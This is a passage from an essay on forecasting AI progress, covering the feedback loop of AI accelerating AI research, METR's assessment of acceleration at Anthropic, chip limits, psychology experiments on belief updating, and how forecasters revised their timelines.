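A technique can also produce several years of fast progress and still turn out to be a level shift. Some forecasters expected this of reasoning models. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In early reasoning models, the second stage used far less compute than the first, so companies could multiply it many times over at little cost until it used about as much as pretraining. Amodei described the inexpensive early gains in his DeepSeek essay, writing that the field was at a "crossover point" where raising second-stage spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

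Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the compute used for pretraining and grows 100-fold a year, while pretraining grows fivefold. The two are equal after about 18 months. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget, so its growth drops from 100-fold a year to fivefold.

The gain from a temporary speedup could still be large. If METR's time horizon doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every 7, it would end up about eleven times as long as the old trend predicted, and every later milestone would come two years earlier than on that trend. A forecaster who projected the 3.5-month pace for another two years would overestimate the horizon by a factor of eleven.

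Supporters of this argument expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but it had not appeared by November 2026. Epoch AI's capabilities index was still rising at the faster pace that began with the first reasoning models. METR's time horizon can't show whether progress has slowed, because its tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models. At Anthropic, progress appears to have sped up further since October 2025.

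These results are stronger evidence against the predicted timing than against the mechanism. Gains from reinforcement learning may have slowed while another source of progress took over, as in Kurzweil's account of successive technologies. The forecast would then depend on whether the new source lasts. The leading candidate for that source is AI's contribution to AI research.

### AI that speeds up AI research

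Feedback is the strongest reason to expect a lasting acceleration, because the gains themselves help to produce further gains. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, model how this works in AI. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. The researchers ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing. In their model that happens when the following product is greater than one:

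loop strength = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rises when a given capability requires less compute. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the authors set the return at 1. For the last term, they find that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute (one natural log unit), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if one index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

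There is little data on that middle term. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the authors think fourfold is very likely too high.

A feedback loop with a strength below one still speeds up progress. At a strength of 0.56, each gain leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, so the total is 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …, or about 2.3 times the original gain. Leaving aside growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as without feedback. The table shows the same calculation for other productivity gains over the same 16 points. The two lowest gains are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical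 workers.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength | Eventual growth, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 12-fold | 17% | 1.01 | keeps accelerating |

The result is also sensitive to the other inputs. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

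Anthropic has tried to measure the effect directly. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses the company's own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. By then, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold speed-up in its overall progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a different conclusion two months later, after an 11-week investigation that included access to scores from unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for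 about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and every other cause faded, the pace would still be about 1.7 times the old one.

How much this should change a forecast depends on evidence that outsiders can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

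The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also be read as showing that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate. A change in the rate of progress is the better explanation only when the unreleased models are included. METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

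Employees' impressions are much weaker evidence. Anthropic staff using the newest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had answered quickly and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to a whole company. Anthropic's measured progress had only doubled.

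The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A 1.4-fold productivity gain would put the loop's strength at a seventh of the threshold, which is within Naam's range. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's internal research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. The length of task they could complete with 80% success stayed at about 15 minutes through the first seven months of 2026, while benchmark trends implied about four hours. Naam also points out that Anthropic's chart of Claude's role in research showed no tasks that Claude completed autonomously.

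This is good evidence that AI could not yet do research alone. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because METR found that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting human researchers. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam, writing in September, also saw no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has since weakened that part of his case. His point about diminishing returns still stands, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

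Diminishing returns could turn even a strong feedback loop into what Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient makes the whole process 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98 times, and no improvement to that step alone can make the process more than twice as efficient.

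AI agents may also do best on the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this by having six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already made 33 times faster. The Decoder reported that the models made only small contributions. This suggests that forecasts based on an early burst of AI-made improvements would overestimate the later pace.

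Fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which a rise in basic research productivity speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. The next few generations of AI models should help to distinguish this kind of speedup from a self-amplifying one. If Anthropic's pace stays at about 1.9 times the old pace while staff and compute grow as before, the loop's strength is probably below one, and the forecaster should use a steeper straight line. If the pace reaches three times the old pace and then four, under the same conditions, a straight line will be too low.

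### Physical limits

Known limits can justify forecasting a slowdown before one appears in the data. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* does this for graphics chips, using data on 1,948 models released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all of the improvement in speed. Epoch AI extended both trends to their limits, setting a hard limit of 0.7 nanometres for transistor size, roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, the number of cores can still grow if each uses fewer transistors, until each has too few to work well.

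Each simulated path therefore bends twice, at median dates of about 2030 and 2033, and then goes flat. Epoch AI predicted the plateau would come between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic.

Chips have already reached the low end of that range. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in January 2025, has 21,760 cores that each do two operations per cycle at 2.4 gigahertz, for a total of about 1.05 × 10^14 operations a second. But miniaturisation has slowed. The highest transistor density on the market rose only about 35% between 2021 and late 2025, whereas doubling every two years would have quadrupled it. This comparison overstates the slowdown because the 2021 leader, Apple's M1, was ahead of the trend. The industry's roadmap has also delayed one target for the spacing of chip features from 2028 to 2033.

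But AI chips kept improving quickly, because designers added circuits for matrix arithmetic and used numbers with fewer bits. Epoch AI's model excluded those circuits, along with chips stacked in three dimensions and any successor to today's transistors. Its forecast may turn out right for 32-bit arithmetic and still be little help in predicting when AI computing will slow down. Designers can't keep reducing the number of bits indefinitely, though, so these gains may only postpone the plateau.

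An early milestone should change long-term forecasts less when a metric is near a physical limit. Suppose a metric doubles every two years and its limit is eight times today's trend value, so it should reach the limit in six years. Then a new chip is twice as fast as expected, and the gain lasts. Without a limit, the ten-year forecast would double. With the limit, the metric reaches it in four years instead of six, and the ten-year forecast doesn't change.

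## How people and forecasting panels have updated

Most people who read about a record-breaking machine adjust their expectations according to how impressive it sounds, without calculating a likelihood ratio. Psychologists have tested this kind of judgement since the 1960s, mostly with coins and coloured balls, where the right answer can be calculated. Their experiments show which kinds of evidence people tend to misjudge. AI forecasters' records are harder to interpret because most contain only a few revisions.

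### Strength and weight of evidence

In some early experiments, people changed their minds too little after seeing a lot of data, and in others they drew firm conclusions from a few observations. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed in 1992 that people make both errors because they respond to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and pay too little attention to its weight, meaning how reliable it is.

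An early draft of their work appears in a report by Tversky (1990), *Decision Under Conflict*. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times in five, without knowing which side. They then saw samples of spins and estimated the chance that the coin favoured heads. If both sides start out equally likely, the right answer depends only on how many more heads than tails there are:

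odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

| Sample | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 59.5% |

Five heads in five coin spins and 19 heads in 33 are equally good evidence, since each has five more heads than tails, but the students found the first far more convincing. In a regression, the lopsidedness of the sample had nearly six times as much influence on their answers as the number of spins, when the two should have had equal influence.

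The same neglect would lead forecasters to overrate a single spectacular record and underrate a long run of slightly above-average years. On a trend with the transistor's volatility of 0.24, one year that beats the average by 0.48 log units is two standard errors above it, and so are nine years that beat it by 0.16 on average, if we treat the old average as exact. The nine years are better evidence of a faster pace, because a one-off jump would show up in only one of them, but each would look too ordinary to make the news.

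In another test described in Tversky's draft, forty students judged coins, knowing before any spins that some were more likely than others to favour heads. They gave the spins too much weight relative to this prior. Similarly, in the earlier example of a cost that fell by 1.5 log units in one year, a forecaster who gave all three explanations equal priors would put the probability of a faster pace at 44% instead of 23.5%.

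### Noticing when a process has changed

Forecasters watching a trend have to decide whether the process behind it has changed. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested how well people do this. A computer drew balls from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, there was a fixed chance that it would switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The researchers varied that chance from about 2% to 20%, and the share of each bin's main colour from 60% to 90%. The lower that share, the weaker the evidence from each ball. Participants always knew both numbers.

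In one experiment, 50 students earned nine cents each time they correctly predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have predicted blue only when the computer was more likely than not to have switched to drawing mostly blue balls. When switches were rarest and the evidence was noisiest, students first predicted blue when the chance of a switch having happened was only 11% on average. When switches were most common and the evidence was clearest, they waited until it was 90%. The 11% may exaggerate the overreaction because a stray guess counts as a first prediction, but guessing can't explain why students waited so long in the other setting.

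Massey and Wu call this pattern system neglect. People react mainly to the signal they see and too little to how often the system changes or how informative its signals are. The pattern describes how reactions differ between settings, so it doesn't imply that people always overreact when a system is stable. When 40 other students stated probabilities instead of predicting colours, they underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings. Even then, a fitted model suggested that they treated a 2% chance of switching as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as 10%.

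A third experiment used sequences for which the correct final probability was about the same in every setting, and 32 students still showed the same pattern. Random errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, since they would push answers down when the correct probability is high and up when it is low.

A metric that has followed a straight line for decades resembles the stable bin. If the evidence is also noisy, such as a benchmark score from an unfamiliar test harness, a forecaster should suspect that she is too ready to believe the trend has changed. She is more likely to be too slow to believe it in a field where the pace changes often and the metric is precise. Real forecasters have a harder job than the students because nobody tells them how often trends change.

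Practice does not reliably correct this. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that people improved with experience on average across 12 settings, but learned virtually nothing in some of them. How much they learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was. A computing trend may change pace only once in a decade or two, so forecasters get very little feedback.

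### Weak signals and strong signals

Most earlier experiments used fairly strong evidence and found that people react too little to it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested a wider range. They presented 500 people with two equally likely possibilities and a signal that pointed to the right one with a known probability. Across 16 signal strengths, people reacted too strongly to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and too weakly to those that were right at least two-thirds of the time. The researchers estimated that the crossover was at 64%.

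One curve describes the results well:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies the curve to a forecaster who initially gives a faster pace a 23.5% probability. The experiment started from 50%, so these numbers are only illustrative.

| True likelihood ratio | Perceived ratio | Correct new probability | Typical new probability |
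|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 25% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 32% | 32% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 48% | 44% |
| 8.8 | 4.9 | 73% | 60% |

The last row is the earlier case of a second fast year, which should raise the probability to 73%. A typical person would stop at about 60%. The error in the first row is small, but it can add up because weak signals are much more common than strong ones. Ten independent pieces of news that each favour a faster pace with a ratio of 1.1 should raise the probability from 23.5% to 44%. Someone who made the first-row error on each piece would reach 57%.

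This calculation assumes that people take in news one piece at a time. When Augenblick and colleagues presented several signals, participants, like the students with the coins, reacted too little to the number. Participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A forecaster of computing might make the same mistake by reading about every product launch instead of waiting for a year of price data.

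The researchers also looked for the pattern in settings with more money at stake, using over five million sports bets and 5,500 trading days of S&P 500 options. The right probabilities are unknown in these settings, so the researchers used a rule about how much beliefs should move. A probability p has an uncertainty of p(1 − p), which falls to zero once the answer is known. If someone updates correctly, the squared changes in their probability add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty.

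Option prices moved too much when the outcome was far away and news was only weakly informative. In the last two weeks before expiry, they moved by the right amount or too little. Forecasts about computing in the 2030s resemble the first case, because this month's news is weak evidence about that decade. Traders and forecasters may differ, but the result suggests that big monthly swings in long-range forecasts are mostly overreaction.

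### The Mathematical Olympiad gold medals

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was just enough for a gold medal. Years earlier, Christiano had put the chance of an AI reaching the gold-medal standard by the end of 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky had put it above 16%.

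Yudkowsky's probability that an AI would win gold was at least twice Christiano's. Now that one has won, someone who had trusted the two equally should favour Yudkowsky's view by at least 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano's view by at least 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Both men thought a medal unlikely, so the result is modest evidence about which of them understands AI progress better.

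Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little about what AI can do, because the set of problems was unlucky. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates Olympiad problems for difficulty. The models solved the five problems he rated 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which he rated 50. Five problems in one contest had been that easy only once before since 2000. The results therefore showed only that the models' limit was somewhere between medium and extremely hard.

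AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in a formal language, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 2025 problem rated 25, in the best of its four attempts.

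Epoch AI considered reliability the main advance, because the new models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs.

Others replied that the real surprise was the kind of system that won. Many people had expected a medal for something like AlphaProof, but OpenAI's winner was a general-purpose language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary English. Epoch AI's own forecast from just before the contest supports this reply. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. It gave language models a 60% chance of solving at least three problems, but only a 5% chance of either producing a creative solution or solving problem 3 or problem 6, usually the two hardest. Solving five of the six problems requires solving at least one of those two, so the forecast implied at most a 5% chance that a language model would solve five, as OpenAI's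 did.

Part of that miss came from the contest, because problem 3 turned out to be easy, with a rating of only 25. Epoch AI had written beforehand that language models solving problem 3 or 6 would "at a minimum, represent a leap forward" in writing proofs, but afterwards it called the gain incremental. The later judgement is reasonable given that rating, and Epoch AI had warned that medals depend on the choice of problems and that it would have to inspect the solutions. Still, a reader who had relied on the earlier statement would have updated far more than Epoch AI did.

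The size of the surprise depends on the starting date, as it did with transistor prices. A gold medal in 2025 was a large surprise relative to 2021 expectations, but a forecaster who had followed AlphaProof and the reasoning models should already have made most of that update by July 2025. Epoch AI's later tests of mathematics benchmarks also suggest that the pace of progress changed with the first reasoning models in September 2024, ten months before the medals.

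The remaining news was that a general model had caught up with specialised ones. It is less certain how far this result applies to other fields. OpenAI said it had not used a method specific to the Olympiad, but outsiders could not check its training. Proofs also have clear standards of correctness that most work lacks. Forecasters should therefore have revised their estimates of language models' ability to write proofs more than their estimates of AI progress in general.

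### What forecasters expected of 2025

A single contest is weak evidence about forecasters. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest began collecting predictions about 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
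| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

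The benchmark forecasts were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-bench record to about 72%, which changed the starting point for some respondents. The five outcomes also depend on many of the same models, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests.

Of all the benchmarks, Cybench had the least accurate forecasts. Some respondents ignored the existing trend because they expected the test to be hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because the scores might alarm people about cyberattacks. Simply extrapolating the trend might have been more accurate in this case.

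Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI found that this explains only part of the gap. The three companies' revenue had actually reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple each year. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19 billion. Respondents also expected public concern to rise much more than it did.

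The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy, and OpenAI raised all three. The average squared error of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

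These respondents were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who gave later dates predicted the benchmark scores about as accurately. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence of whose long-range view is right, because people who agree on next year's scores can disagree about how much the scores mean.

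Other panels have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), and AI results have exceeded several of its panels' median forecasts. Epoch AI's review also cites a study in which superforecasters and biology experts greatly underestimated how much AI would help people with dangerous biological work. Together with the revenue forecasts, these misses suggest that even people who expect fast progress can set their medians too low.

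### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

We can judge how someone updated only if they forecast the same thing at least twice. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, revised his forecasts after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

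He made these cuts even though progress had sped up. By his estimate, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically. But at the start of the year he had thought it quite plausible that the horizon would reach eight hours by August, and GPT-5 fell well short. Conservation of expected evidence implies that a forecaster who expected a big jump should become less confident when it doesn't arrive.

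One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap rather than as strong as possible. The objection is somewhat persuasive, although he also cited the rest of the year's results. He then predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on METR's newer tasks, that implies about 7.5 hours in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours that month, roughly four months ahead of his forecast. One noisy measurement doesn't show that his update was a mistake.

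Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, revised in the other direction. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that she now expected more than 100 hours.

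Most of her revision came from expecting faster growth, and the rest from the higher starting level. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, so her January median implied that the horizon would double in a little under six months. On that path, the best model in February would have reached 6.7 hours, and the actual result of 12 hours was 1.8 times as high. If she had treated the whole surprise as a one-off jump, her December forecast would have risen to about 43 hours. To get from 12 hours in February to 100 in December, the horizon has to double every three and a half months.

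Cotra based her large update on more than Opus 4.6's headline time horizon, which was very hard to measure. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents had built a web browser and a compiler that would have taken people weeks or months. The pace in her new forecast was also close to the doubling every 109 days that METR had already measured on its older tasks.

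Her January forecast was probably too narrow. At one doubling every 109 days, the horizon would have passed 60 hours by the end of 2026, well above her 80th percentile of 40 hours. A bell curve fitted to the logarithms of her January figures gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours, yet within weeks she thought such a result likely. If she had started with a wider range, she would have needed to revise it less.

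She greatly revised her forecast for a measure of software skill, but her broader forecast, which also depends on research judgement and creativity, barely changed. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters had told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right.

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward in April 2026. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus moved its median date for "weakly general AI" later. Both groups saw the same AI models, but the two changes don't necessarily conflict.

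A median date can move later without anybody expecting slower progress. If a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening in every month until it happens, the median always stays the same distance in the future, so after eleven months without the event, it has moved eleven months later. Checking whether the Metaculus crowd changed its mind about the pace of progress would require comparing its chances for the remaining months before and after, not just its medians. The Metaculus question also requires one system to pass several specified tests, so its date depends partly on whether anyone runs them.

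### Evidence of updating too much or too little

These records don't show a general tendency to update too much or too little. The forecasts themselves had errors, including revenue forecasts that were too low and a time-horizon range that was probably too narrow, but a forecaster can start from a bad estimate and still respond correctly to new evidence. Greenblatt moved to a later date and Cotra to an earlier one, both for sensible reasons. The final outcomes needed to judge these revisions aren't known yet.

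A fair test would collect many revised forecasts of yes-or-no questions, wait for the outcomes, and fit

outcome − old forecast = b × (new forecast − old forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If revisions are the right size on average, b is 1. If b is above 1, forecasters should have moved further, and if it is below 1, they moved too far. For example, if b is 0.5, each revision should have been half as large.

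To distinguish b = 0.5 from b = 1 at two standard errors, this test needs about 320 independent questions if revisions are about ten percentage points, or about 36 if they are about 30 points. Questions about AI benchmarks are far from independent, so the real numbers would be higher. A few well-known forecasters who each publish one or two revisions a year will not produce enough data in time to be useful.

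The movement test from the betting study can start earlier, because it doesn't require final outcomes. Somebody who gives an event a 25% chance should expect the squared changes in her probability to add up to about 0.19 by the time the question is settled. Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% added 0.01. Someone who went back and forth between 25% and 45% every month would reach that total in five months without getting closer to an answer. Such swings across many questions would show overreaction, but one forecaster's swings on one question might just reflect unusual news.

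Each forecast should also get an accuracy score, such as the squared error, at every date. Otherwise, a forecaster who never changed her mind because she ignored evidence might look stable. If a forecaster's revised forecasts are more accurate than her old ones on the same questions, the revisions helped, even if they were not the ideal size.

### Writing down the update in advance

A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by deciding how she will respond to news before it arrives. She lists the possible results of the next test, gives each a probability, and writes down what she would predict about some later event after each one. This makes her consider how likely an impressive result already was. It also makes it harder to explain away a result she dislikes.

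Suppose a forecaster following the cost of a new kind of chip thinks there is a 30% chance that next year's improvement will be above some threshold. If it is, she gives a 60% chance that the following year's will be too, and if it isn't, 10%. Her overall forecast for the second year should be the weighted average, 25%. If she would have said 40% when asked directly, she can correct her numbers before any news arrives.

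Suppose the first year beats the threshold and, in her excitement, she announces 85% instead of 60%. She should keep both forecasts and score them when the second year's result is known.

| Forecast for the second year | Squared error if above threshold | Squared error if below |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before any news (25%) | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Written in advance for this result (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |
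| Announced on the day (85%) | 0.02 | 0.72 |

A single case can't show whether a forecaster's reaction on the day of an announcement reflects new information or only excitement, because the most extreme forecast scores best whenever it points the right way. Over many cases, her same-day forecasts should score better on average than her planned ones if she has good reasons to depart from the plan, for example because the announcement reveals a cause she had not considered. Only the conditional forecast for the result that occurred can be scored, so she needs roughly twice as many questions to test two possible responses equally often.

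The conditions for updating a forecast have to describe the evidence that matters. Epoch AI's rule for the Olympiad referred to problem 3, which is usually hard but was not in 2025. A rule based on Chen's difficulty ratings, such as a big update if a language model solves a problem rated 35 or higher, would have led to the conclusion Epoch AI reached afterwards. Forecasters could have written that rule before the contest because the ratings use the same scale every year.

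The forecast also has to remain measurable. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in 2025, so the survey's question about it had no answer. Cotra's two forecasts, 24 hours and more than 100 hours, have a similar problem because METR's current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. She could have named a fallback measure, such as the share of a fixed set of long tasks that models complete.

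Writing down a likelihood ratio for each possible result also helps, since people who judge by feel overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. A forecaster who decided in January that another record on a familiar benchmark would have a ratio of 1.1 can use that number when the record comes, however much attention it gets. If she decided that a second year of doubled progress would have a ratio of 9, she has a written reason to change her forecast more than feels natural. She can also check the ratios later. Across many results that she rated at 9, the odds on a faster pace should have risen to about nine times her earlier odds, on average.
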